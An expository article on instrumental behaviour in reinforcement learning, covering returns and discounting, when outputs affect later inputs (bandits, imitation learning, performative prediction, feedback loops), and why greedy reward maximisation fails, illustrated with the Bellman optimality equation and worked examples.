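# Instrumental behaviour in reinforcement learning: choosing outputs for the later reward they make possible

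## Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards outputs that bring higher numbers. Gureckis's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* cites its use in programs that play backgammon and Go at the level of the best humans, in drones that fly through forests without a pilot, and in fine-tuning large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

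Reinforcement learning grew out of psychology and applied mathematics. Psychologists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries found that animals could learn quite complicated behaviour from rewards and punishments, without instructions or examples to copy. Applied mathematicians separately studied how to make a series of decisions when each one affects the next, and in 1957 Richard Bellman introduced the Markov decision process as a framework for such problems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that the two lines of work met near the end of the twentieth century, when researchers noticed that dopamine activity in monkeys' brains closely matched a quantity in one of the mathematicians' learning algorithms. The phrase "reinforcement learning" still means somewhat different things to psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists. Here it refers, as in computer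 science, to a class of learning problems and the algorithms for solving them.

### Once round the loop

Researchers call the learning system the **agent** and everything outside it the **environment**. "Agent" is a technical term here and does not imply wishes or awareness. Each output of the agent is called an **action**.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), gives the example of a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent is the program that makes the robot's high-level decisions. It can send the robot to search for cans, keep it still until somebody brings one, or send it back to its base to recharge.

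In one pass through the loop, the agent receives the battery gauge reading "high" as input and outputs "search". The robot finds a can, and the agent receives a reward of +1. Searching has also drained the battery, so the agent's next input is "low". If the agent outputs "search" again, the robot may find more cans, or its battery may run flat, in which case somebody has to rescue it and the reward is −3.

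The **reward** is always a single number that follows one action, and the designer decides what earns it. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and the calculation of the reward even when it happens inside the robot's casing. By the same rule, the battery is part of the environment, because the agent can influence its charge only through its actions.

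The **state** is the full situation of the environment, and the **observation** is the part of it that the agent receives as input. In chess the two are the same, because the whole board is visible. Gureckis points out that a person deciding when to cross a busy street takes in only some of what is going on. The can-collecting robot would also have a partial view in a real office, because its sensors can't detect cans behind doors. In Sutton and Barto's simplified version, only the battery level matters, so the gauge reading is the whole state. Most of the theory assumes that the agent observes the whole state. An agent with a partial view can sometimes make up for part of what it misses by remembering earlier observations.

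A **policy** is the rule by which the agent turns an input into an action. It may always choose the same action for a given input ("recharge whenever the gauge reads low") or give each action a probability ("when the gauge reads low, recharge nine times in ten and otherwise wait"). The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In this framework, learning means changing the policy based on experience.

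Many tasks are divided into separate stretches called **episodes**, such as one game of chess or one run through a maze. When an episode ends, the environment resets, and how the next one starts does not depend on how the last one finished. Other tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, continue without these breaks. The can-collecting job could be either kind. If the robot starts each morning in the same place with a full battery, a working day is an episode.

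### From reward to return

A reward rates one step. To rate a whole course of action, the theory adds rewards up, and for that it needs some notation. Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the agent takes action $a_t$, and the reward that follows this action is $r_t$. (Sutton and Barto write $R_{t+1}$ for the same number, because it arrives together with the next state. Both conventions are common, and readers who move between sources should expect the labels to shift by one. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, writes $r_t$.)

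The **return** from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step on, with later rewards scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the task is divided into episodes, the sum stops at the end of the current one. The **discount factor** $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

Suppose the robot has four steps left in its day and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It searches and finds two cans, searches again and finds one, goes back to recharge, then searches once more and finds three.

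| Step | Action | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | search | 2 | 5.087 |
| 1 | search | 1 | 3.43 |
| 2 | recharge | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | search | 3 | 3 |

The last column is easiest to fill in from the bottom up, because each return equals the reward at that step plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, or $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Recharging brought a reward of 0 and was followed by a return of 2.7. This doesn't prove that recharging was a good idea, because a return counts later rewards whatever caused them, and the robot might have found those three cans anyway.

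The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead rewards still count in training, a distance that researchers call the **horizon**. With $\gamma = 0$, the return is just the immediate reward, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, and one fifty steps away keeps about 0.5%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward at fifty steps keeps about 60%. Discounting is also useful mathematically because an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit in a task that never ends. If $\gamma$ is below 1, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

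The discount factor has no settled interpretation, and Jensen offers three. It may describe an agent that really does prefer reward sooner. It may represent the risk that the task stops. If the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, the chance of still being in it $k$ steps later is $\gamma^k$, which is exactly the weight in the formula. It may also be only a tool for making learning less noisy. Jensen thinks the last reading best fits the usual practice of scoring agents after training without any discount. If that is right, a designer may care about the total reward over a whole episode and still train the agent on a sum that gives almost no weight to rewards near the end.

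Returns vary from one run to the next, since the environment involves chance and so may the policy. The **value** of a state is the return to expect from it on average, given that the agent follows a certain policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The **action value** $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. In principle, we can therefore resolve the doubt about the three cans by comparing the value of recharging at that point with the value of searching or waiting.

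A state's value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward for leaving it, as a toy example from Sutton and Barto shows. An agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A gives a reward of 10 but takes the agent to the bottom edge, while any move from square B gives only 5 but takes it to the middle. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of A is $10 + 0.9 \times (-1.3) \approx 8.8$, which is less than its reward because the agent lands on a square with a value of −1.3. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because the square where the agent lands has a positive value.

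All these values are for the random policy, and a better policy would change them. Sutton and Barto's golf example shows an extreme case. Each stroke gives a reward of −1, so for a golfer who only ever uses a putter, a tee six strokes from the hole has a value of −6. A sand trap has a value of minus infinity, because no putt gets the ball out. The same trap would have a finite value for a golfer who used a club that could get the ball out.

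### Two senses of "instrumental"

An **instrumental action**, such as recharging, is one worth taking for the later reward it makes possible, even if it brings less reward now. In psychology, the word "instrumental" has a different meaning, and the two are easy to confuse because both appear in writing about reinforcement learning.

In psychology, instrumental behaviour is behaviour that an animal has learned through its consequences. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by, for example, clawing at a loop of string. At first the cats scratched at everything. Over repeated trials they stopped making useless movements, and a cat's escape time might fall from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Psychologists call this kind of learning instrumental conditioning or, after B. F. Skinner, operant conditioning. They contrast it with Pavlov's experiments, in which food followed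 the signal whatever the dog did.

Philosophers use "instrumental" for the relation of a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person as instrumentally rational "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". In the entry's broad sense, a means can cause its end, as flicking a switch causes a light to come on. It can also meet a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it, or prevent an obstacle, as when a vaccination helps a pupil finish the school year by preventing an illness. A means need not be certain to work. Recharging the robot is most like registering for the conference, because it meets a precondition for collecting cans.

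A means is valuable because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates this with the question of why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, and if we keep asking why, we must eventually reach something that is good for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, reward plays this role, and an action that earns no reward itself can have value only through the rewards that follow it. However, philosophers who discuss intrinsic value usually have moral worth in mind, while a reward is a number that a designer chose, possibly badly.

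The psychologist's and philosopher's senses of "instrumental" often fit the same behaviour, but neither implies the other. Someone who registers for a conference for the first time is taking a means to an end without having learned to do so from past registrations. Conversely, an agent can learn from experience to press a button that gives an immediate reward of 1 rather than a button that gives nothing. If the choice changes nothing afterwards, the action has no value beyond that reward. From here on, "instrumental" refers to a means to an end unless it appears next to "conditioning" or "psychology".

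Recharging can help the robot earn later reward even if it rolled back to its base by accident. But Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, counts an output as instrumental behaviour only if the system produces it because outputs of that kind contribute to good performance over an episode. Whether a system meets that condition depends on how it learned.

### Learning from labels and learning from reward

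In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes observations as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs improve. Butlin's example of the ordinary procedure is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each picture, the network assigns a probability to every category. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label, works out which small change to each weight would bring the output closer to that label, and makes those changes. This is **supervised learning**, or learning from labelled examples.

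A reward carries much less information than a label. Gureckis compares it to a school grade. A student can learn from a low mark that the work was poor, but cannot work out the right answers from the mark alone. Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games. DQN's inputs were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were joystick moves, and its reward was the game score. After each move it received the change in the score and the next screen, but not the correct move or even the true value of the move it had just made. A move that leaves the score unchanged may be the only way to reach the part of the game where the points are.

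Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised learning in that a system's outputs affect its later inputs. AlexNet trains on a fixed collection of pictures, and mistaking a panda for a football doesn't change which picture comes next. But DQN's next screen depends on its last move, and the can-collecting agent's next gauge reading depends on whether it sent the robot out or kept it still. Butlin argues that to do well over an episode, such a system has to learn which actions bring the most immediate reward and also make use of its influence on what it will encounter next.

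A system can learn to choose outputs for the later reward they make possible only if its later inputs depend on its earlier outputs and its learning method gives an output credit for what comes after it. Butlin notes that even if AlexNet's answers did influence which pictures came next, its training would not take this into account, because it compares each answer only with the label for the current picture. A system can therefore affect its future inputs without being trained to favour one effect over another.

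## When an output changes later inputs

Whether a system affects its future inputs is a question of cause and effect, and we can ask it without knowing how the system learned or what reward it receives. An output changes the next input if the probabilities of the possible next inputs differ according to which output the system gives, with everything else held fixed. Write $s_t$ for the full state at step $t$, $a$ and $a'$ for two possible actions, and $o_{t+1}$ for the next observation. The dependence exists if, for at least one state and one pair of actions,

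$$P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathrm{do}(a_t = a)) \neq P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathrm{do}(a_t = a'))$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a_t = a)$, from causal inference, means that somebody sets the action to $a$ from outside instead of letting the policy choose it. The can-collecting robot passes this test easily, since searching can drain its battery and waiting does not. Some effects are delayed, as when a robot shuts a door and finds its way blocked an hour later. For those, we apply the same comparison to a later observation $o_{t+k}$.

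### Effect or correlation

An output can predict the next input well without affecting it. Suppose a program labels the frames of a recorded film. When it outputs "cat", the next frame nearly always shows a cat. But if somebody forced the program to output "dog" instead, the next frame would still show the cat, because the film fixes what comes next.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect because it cannot be seen in the records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, discuss a lender whose model predicts which applicants will fail to repay. The lender charges risky-looking applicants more interest, which makes it harder for them to repay. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same financial details, the records never contain two applicants with the same details but different predictions. Nobody can tell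 from the records alone how many people defaulted because of their finances and how many because of the interest rate.

Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this, because similar applicants then get different predictions and the lender can compare what happens to them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that the effect can be recovered without deliberate randomness under certain conditions, such as when predictions jump between a few discrete values while the outcome varies smoothly with the applicant's details. The robot has the same problem as the lender. If it has always recharged when its battery was low, its log contains no evidence of what would have happened if it had searched instead.

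### Supervised learning, bandits and Markov decision processes

The test separates three standard kinds of learning problem.

| Setting | Distribution of the next input | What the output affects |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on independent, identically distributed data | $P(x_{t+1})$ | The error on the current example |
| Contextual bandit | $P(s_{t+1})$ | The current reward |
| Markov decision process (MDP) | $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | The current reward and the next state |

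"Independent, identically distributed" means every example comes from the same source and no example influences another. AlexNet's pictures fit this description well enough.

In a **contextual bandit**, the system sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, but its choice does not affect the next situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives online advertising as an example. The web page is the situation, the advertisement is the action, and how well the advertisement does depends on the page. A bandit learner has more influence over its data than AlexNet has, because it finds out the reward only for the advertisement it shows, but it does not influence which pages come up.

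In an MDP, the action also affects the next state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, draws bandits and MDPs as causal diagrams, and only the MDP diagram has an arrow from the action to the next state. The survey also treats the contextual bandit as an MDP with one-step episodes. Training a language model on single replies uses this same setup.

The same task can be a contextual bandit problem or an MDP, depending on the circumstances. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), treating a series of different patients is a contextual problem, because treating one patient doesn't change the condition of the next. If the same patient comes back every week, the doctor's earlier choices have helped determine the patient's current condition, and the problem is an MDP. Describing a problem as a bandit therefore assumes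 that outputs don't affect later inputs, which can be false. For example, if an advertisement irritates visitors so much that they stop coming, it changes which pages the system will have to fill.

### Copying a teacher

The effect of outputs on later inputs matters even when there is no reward. In **imitation learning**, a system learns to copy an expert from recordings of what the expert did in each situation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label.

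Suppose a program has learned to steer by copying recordings of a good driver. Once the program is in control, its own actions determine which situations come next. If it drifts a little towards the verge, it gets a view of the road that appears nowhere in the recordings. It has no example of how to steer back from there, so it may well drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the copy makes a mistake in a situation of the kind the expert met, and let the task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, we would expect $\epsilon T$ of them. When they do have an effect, the guarantee is much weaker:

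$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the copy and $J(\pi^*)$ is that of the expert. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, $\epsilon T$ is 1 and $\epsilon T^2$ is 100. The total cost of 100 steps can't exceed 100, so the bound excludes no possible value of $J(\pi)$.

The number of mistakes depends on whether the copy can recover. If it never does, and every action after the first mistake is also wrong, the probability of having gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$. Adding this up gives about 0.53 expected mistakes over 10 steps and about 37 over 100. Making the task ten times as long therefore multiplies the expected number of mistakes by about 70, whereas independent mistakes would increase only tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.

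*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a milder case, in which the learner has to continue a sequence and its input at each step is its own previous output. With the same numbers, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes. For example, if the sequence alternates between 0 and 1, one slip makes everything the learner outputs wrong until a second slip happens to correct it.

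The remedy, which Ross and colleagues called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to get the expert's advice on the situations the learner itself reaches. DAgger first trains a policy on the expert's recordings, as behaviour cloning does. It then runs that policy, records the situations that arise, and has the expert label each one with the action to take. It adds these labelled situations to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats. The driving program would now drift towards the verge during training, and the expert would label that view "steer left".

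If a policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $u \epsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 3$ and the earlier numbers, the extra cost is at most 3. But if one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

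Later work has made the case against plain copying less clear-cut. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, a standard measure that heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one policy throughout and can represent the expert's, the bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows only in proportion to $T$. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for more advice can't improve on that bound. The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's inequality, but it shows that starting from a given error rate per step, as they do, can make copying look worse than it is. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction with the expert to help in practice, and think the usual theoretical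 assumptions are too coarse to explain when.

Copying errors can be worse for robots, whose actions are often continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a copy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves, if the copied policy is smooth and deterministic. In one of their simulations, applying no control at all led to larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than every learned policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better than ordinary copying, and sufficiently varied demonstrations can also limit the growth in error.

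This problem especially affects language models that work on a task over many turns, because each new input includes what the model wrote earlier. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had a weaker model start fixing a software bug and a stronger model take over at a random turn. They then trained the weaker model on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. This raised the share of bugs fixed on a standard test by a relative 14% for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one, compared with training on the stronger model's complete runs.

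Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed the two models turn by turn and recorded the stronger model's answer at every turn. A small model trained this way fixed 27.3% of the bugs on the same test, against 22.9% with plain imitation. They also measured how far the student's output probabilities were from the teacher's in situations the student reached. With plain imitation, which trains the student on situations the teacher reached, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With mixed runs it stayed near 0.10. The measurement covers one model size and 100 tasks, but the theory would lead us to expect the rise.

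### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also affect what it predicts. A forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it, and a high predicted risk of default can lead a lender to charge an interest rate that causes the default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction*. In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from one fixed distribution, but in **performative prediction** they come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the weights $\theta$ of the model in use.

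There are then two different things that "the best model" could mean. Let $\ell(z; \theta)$ be the loss, or error, of model $\theta$ on an example $z$. A **stable point** is a model that has the lowest loss on the data that result from using it:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

An **optimal point** is a model that has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself bring about:

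$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these can differ, and the same arithmetic works for a school. Suppose a school predicts that each pupil in a group will pass an exam with probability $p$, and that teachers encourage pupils with high predictions more, so that the share who pass is $0.6 + 0.2p$. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

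If the school starts by predicting 50%, 70% of the pupils pass. The next year it predicts 70%, and 74% pass. The year after that it predicts 74%, and 74.8% pass. The figures approach 75%, which is the stable point because 75% of pupils pass when the school predicts 75%. The average loss at that prediction is 0.1875.

A prediction of 83.3% would have a lower average loss, 0.1833, even though it would be wrong, since only 76.7% of the pupils would pass. Results are easier to predict the further the pass rate is from 50%, and here that benefit is slightly larger than the loss added by predicting too high. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) separates these two ways of lowering the loss into "learning", which is fitting the data as they are, and "steering", which is moving the data to where they are easier to fit. The school's yearly update never arrives at 83.3%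 because it treats last year's results as fixed.

Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if the loss function is well-behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Even then, the stable point may be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss, counting each model's effect on the data.

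A prediction that changes only its own outcome doesn't strictly meet this section's definition, because it doesn't change later inputs. The encouraged pupil's exam result affects the loss, as a bandit's action affects its reward, but it has no effect on the next pupil's school record. Later inputs change when the prediction's consequences become part of them. That would happen if the pupil returned the next year with a better record, or if loan applicants changed their number of credit lines because they knew that the bank's model used it.

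### A warning, a forecast and a model's own labels

A justified collision warning can look like a false alarm afterwards because it changes the system's next input. The driver hears the warning and brakes, so the next sensor reading shows a clear gap. If the system had not sounded the warning, that reading would have shown the car ahead getting closer. A log of warnings followed by safe journeys might therefore look like a list of false alarms, and an engineer who retrained the system on it could teach it not to warn drivers. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) makes the same point about a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then appears to have been inaccurate.

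Such a warning may have no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the event happens only if its predicted probability is below one half, so repeated retraining moves the prediction back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 1950s result by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, which shows that some prediction will come true if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. Suppose drivers brake more often when the stated risk $p$ is higher, so that the chance of a collision is $0.9 - 0.8p$. A stated risk of 50% is then correct. A stated risk of 100% is badly wrong but cuts the chance of a collision to 10%, so accuracy is a poor goal for a warning meant to prevent the event.

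Whether a weather forecast changes the system's later inputs depends on what the system receives. Tomorrow's rain doesn't depend on today's forecast, so a system that receives only air pressure and rainfall fails the test, however well its forecasts match its later inputs. But forecasts do affect people, so if the system also receives the number of visitors at the beach, a forecast of rain can change its next input. The economist Oskar Morgenstern made this distinction between natural and social events in 1928, when he argued that published economic forecasts would undermine their own accuracy.

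The last case is a model retrained on data that include its own outputs. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a program that tags photographs on the internet. In each round, people tag some new photographs, the program tags others, and its developers train a new version on the whole collection. Suppose the collection consists of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show what their jobs are, and 67% of the tags are "nurse". A program that always picks the more likely tag will tag every new photograph "nurse". If it tags as many photographs as the collection already contains, the share of "nurse" tags rises to 83%. A program that picks tags at random in the proportions it learned will keep the share at 67%.

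Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on this drift. If people add $m$ examples per round and the model adds $k$, and the model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$, the total drift stays below $\delta(m+k)/m$, provided that $\delta$ doesn't grow as the collection does. When people and the model add equal numbers of examples, this limit is $2\delta$. In their experiments, feedback strongly increased gender bias in a system that labelled people's roles in pictures. Feedback also made a text generator more toxic and repetitive, though much less when the generator sampled words at random than when it searched for the most probable text.

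By the definition, the tagging program does not affect its own next input. Taori and Hashimoto assume that people go on taking the same kinds of photographs, so tagging one picture "nurse" does not affect which picture comes next. A recommender system that changes its users' tastes would break this assumption, causing a change in its inputs that researchers call auto-induced distributional shift. The training procedure, however, takes the whole tagged collection as its input, and that collection does depend on earlier outputs. The blog post *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) compares such cycles of deployment and retraining to the reinforcement learning loop, and notes that a longer wait between updates gives the current model more time to shape the next one's data. But each round of training on the photographs still works as AlexNet's did, so a tag gets no credit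 for making the next collection easier to match.

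## Why maximising immediate reward fails

An agent that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward can do badly even if it knows every action's reward exactly. A problem with two states, L and H, shows this. In L, the agent can "take", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in L, or "invest", which gives 0 and moves it to H. In H, it can only take, which gives 3 and leaves it in H. The task never ends, and the discount factor is 0.9.

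A steady reward of 1 per step is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so H, with a steady reward of 3, is worth 30. We can use this value to calculate what different plans are worth to an agent that starts in L.

| Plan | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Invest at once | 0, 3, 3, 3, … | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| Take once, then invest | 1, 0, 3, 3, … | 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 |
| Take for ever | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |

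Investing at once is the best plan. Taking even once beforehand lowers the return by 1.7, because it gives a reward of 1 but delays all later rewards by a step. A greedy agent compares only the immediate rewards, 1 for taking and 0 for investing, so it takes. This leaves it in L, where it faces the same choice again, so it keeps taking forever and its return is 10.

### The premises

The greedy agent does badly here because three things are true at once:

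1. The designer judges the agent by its return.
2. The agent's actions affect which states it reaches later.
3. Some states offer more future reward than others.

Under these conditions, the best action can be one that brings less reward now. To see exactly when this happens, write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ for the expected immediate reward of action $a$. Let $g$ be the greedy action and $a$ some other action. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, $a$ is better than $g$ when

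$$r(s,g) - r(s,a) \;<\; \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s,g]\big)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The left side is the reward that the agent gives up now. The right side is the improvement in its position, discounted by one step. In L, investing gives up 1 and gains $0.9 \times (30 - 27) = 2.7$.

If any of the three premises is false, the right side is zero and giving up immediate reward can't be worthwhile. For example, if the designer cares only about immediate reward, then $\gamma = 0$ and taking the immediate reward in L is the correct action.

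Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 again but the next state depends only on a coin toss, whatever the agent does. Investing then reduces the immediate reward by 1 and has no effect on later rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto point out that if actions influence only the immediate reward, a myopic agent can maximise the return by maximising each reward separately. This is why choosing advertisements greedily is safe in a true bandit problem, as long as the expected reward of each advertisement is already known.

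If the agent does control its state, but taking in H gives a reward of only 1, both states have a value of 10. Investing is then worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, less than the 10 from taking.

Even when all three premises hold, the greedy action may still be best. If taking in H gave a reward of 1.05, H would be a slightly better state than L, but investing would be worth only 9.45. *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels* (2013) gives a less trivial example, in which an agent chooses which of several communication channels to sense at each step. The paper proves that, under four assumptions, the myopic policy achieves the highest expected discounted reward even over an infinite horizon.

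In many tasks, immediate reward gives no guidance because every action gives the same reward. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car starts in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal. The car first has to drive away from the goal, up the opposite slope, to build up speed. Every step before the goal gives the same negative reward, so a greedy agent has no basis for choosing a direction.

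Most moves in Sutton and Barto's five-by-five grid give no reward, but any move from square A gives 10 and puts the agent four squares away. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight back to A each time and so collects 10 every five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the value of A from 8.8 under the random policy to $10/(1-0.9^5) \approx 24.4$.

### The Bellman optimality equation

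Comparing every possible plan is practical only in tiny problems. With two actions per state, there are 1,024 sequences of ten actions. Bellman's method avoids comparing them all by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can come next.

The starting point is the rule that links each return to the next one, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Suppose the agent is in state $s$, takes action $a$, and acts as well as possible from then on. In an MDP, the next state $s'$ contains everything that matters for the future. The best return the agent can expect from there is therefore $V^*(s')$, however it got there. Averaging over the possible next states gives the value of taking $a$ first:

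$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

The agent can choose any action, so the most it can expect from $s$ is the largest of these numbers:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

This is the **Bellman optimality equation**. The term $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and a greedy agent maximises only this term. The sum is the average value of the state the action leads to, and $\gamma$ discounts it by one step. The maximum picks the action with the largest total of the two.

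In the two-state problem, the equation for H is $V^*(H) = 3 + 0.9\,V^*(H)$, which gives 30. The equation for L is

$$V^*(L) = \max\{\,1 + 0.9\,V^*(L),\;\; 0 + 0.9 \times 30\,\}$$

If taking were the best action, $V^*(L)$ would be 10. But investing is worth 27, so investing is the best action and $V^*(L)$ is 27.

Although the unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, exactly one set of values satisfies the equations for all the states if $\gamma$ is below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of course notes, describes how to find these values by value iteration. We start with a value of 0 for every state, work out the right side of each equation, use the results as the new values, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. In the two-state problem, the first round gives L a value of 1 and H a value of 3, and taking is the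 best action in L. In the second round, taking in L is worth 1.9 and investing is worth 2.7, and investing remains the better action in every later round. This calculation requires knowing the rewards and probabilities in advance. An agent without that knowledge has to estimate the values from experience, for example with Q-learning.

The equation also shows when the can-collecting robot should recharge. Sutton and Barto leave most of the robot's numbers open, so suppose that searching brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1. Searching with a high battery leaves it high half the time. Searching with a low battery runs it flat three times in ten, which costs 3 and ends with a rescue and a full battery. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the high state has a value of 13.79 and the low state 12.41. When the battery is low, the choice looks like this:

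| Action | Immediate reward | Discounted value of next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 11.17 | 12.17 |
| Search | 0.5 | 11.54 | 12.04 |
| Recharge | 0 | 12.41 | 12.41 |

Recharging has the lowest immediate reward but the highest total. A greedy robot would wait instead. Since waiting leaves the battery low, the robot would keep waiting forever, and its return would be 10.

An agent can compare actions one step at a time and still act optimally if it compares their long-term value rather than their immediate reward. Sutton and Barto note that $V^*$ already takes all future reward into account, so an agent with $V^*$ needs to look only one step ahead. An agent with $Q^*$ doesn't need to look ahead at all, because it can pick the action with the highest value. Exact values are seldom available, so in practice learning systems use approximations. Backgammon, for example, has about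 $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take the fastest computers of the time thousands of years.

### How much a greedy agent can lose

There is no limit in general to how much a greedy agent can lose. Suppose that taking in H pays $R$ instead of 3. The greedy agent never leaves L, so its return is still 10. Investing is worth $9R$, so the greedy agent loses $9R - 10$. This is 17 for $R = 3$, 890 for $R = 100$ and 8,990 for $R = 1{,}000$. For other discount factors, the loss is

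$$\frac{\gamma R - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

whenever investing is the better choice. As long as $\gamma$ is above 0, we can make this as large as we like by raising $R$. The greedy agent's share of the best possible return, $1/(\gamma R)$, shrinks towards zero, so we can't even promise that a greedy agent will always get, say, a tenth of what was available.

If all rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, a greedy agent can lose only a limited amount. It gets the highest available reward at the current step, so it can fall behind an optimal agent only at later steps, and by at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ at each. Its loss is therefore at most $\gamma(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. This limit grows with $\gamma$, because later rewards count for more. For rewards between 0 and 3, it is 27 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 297 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

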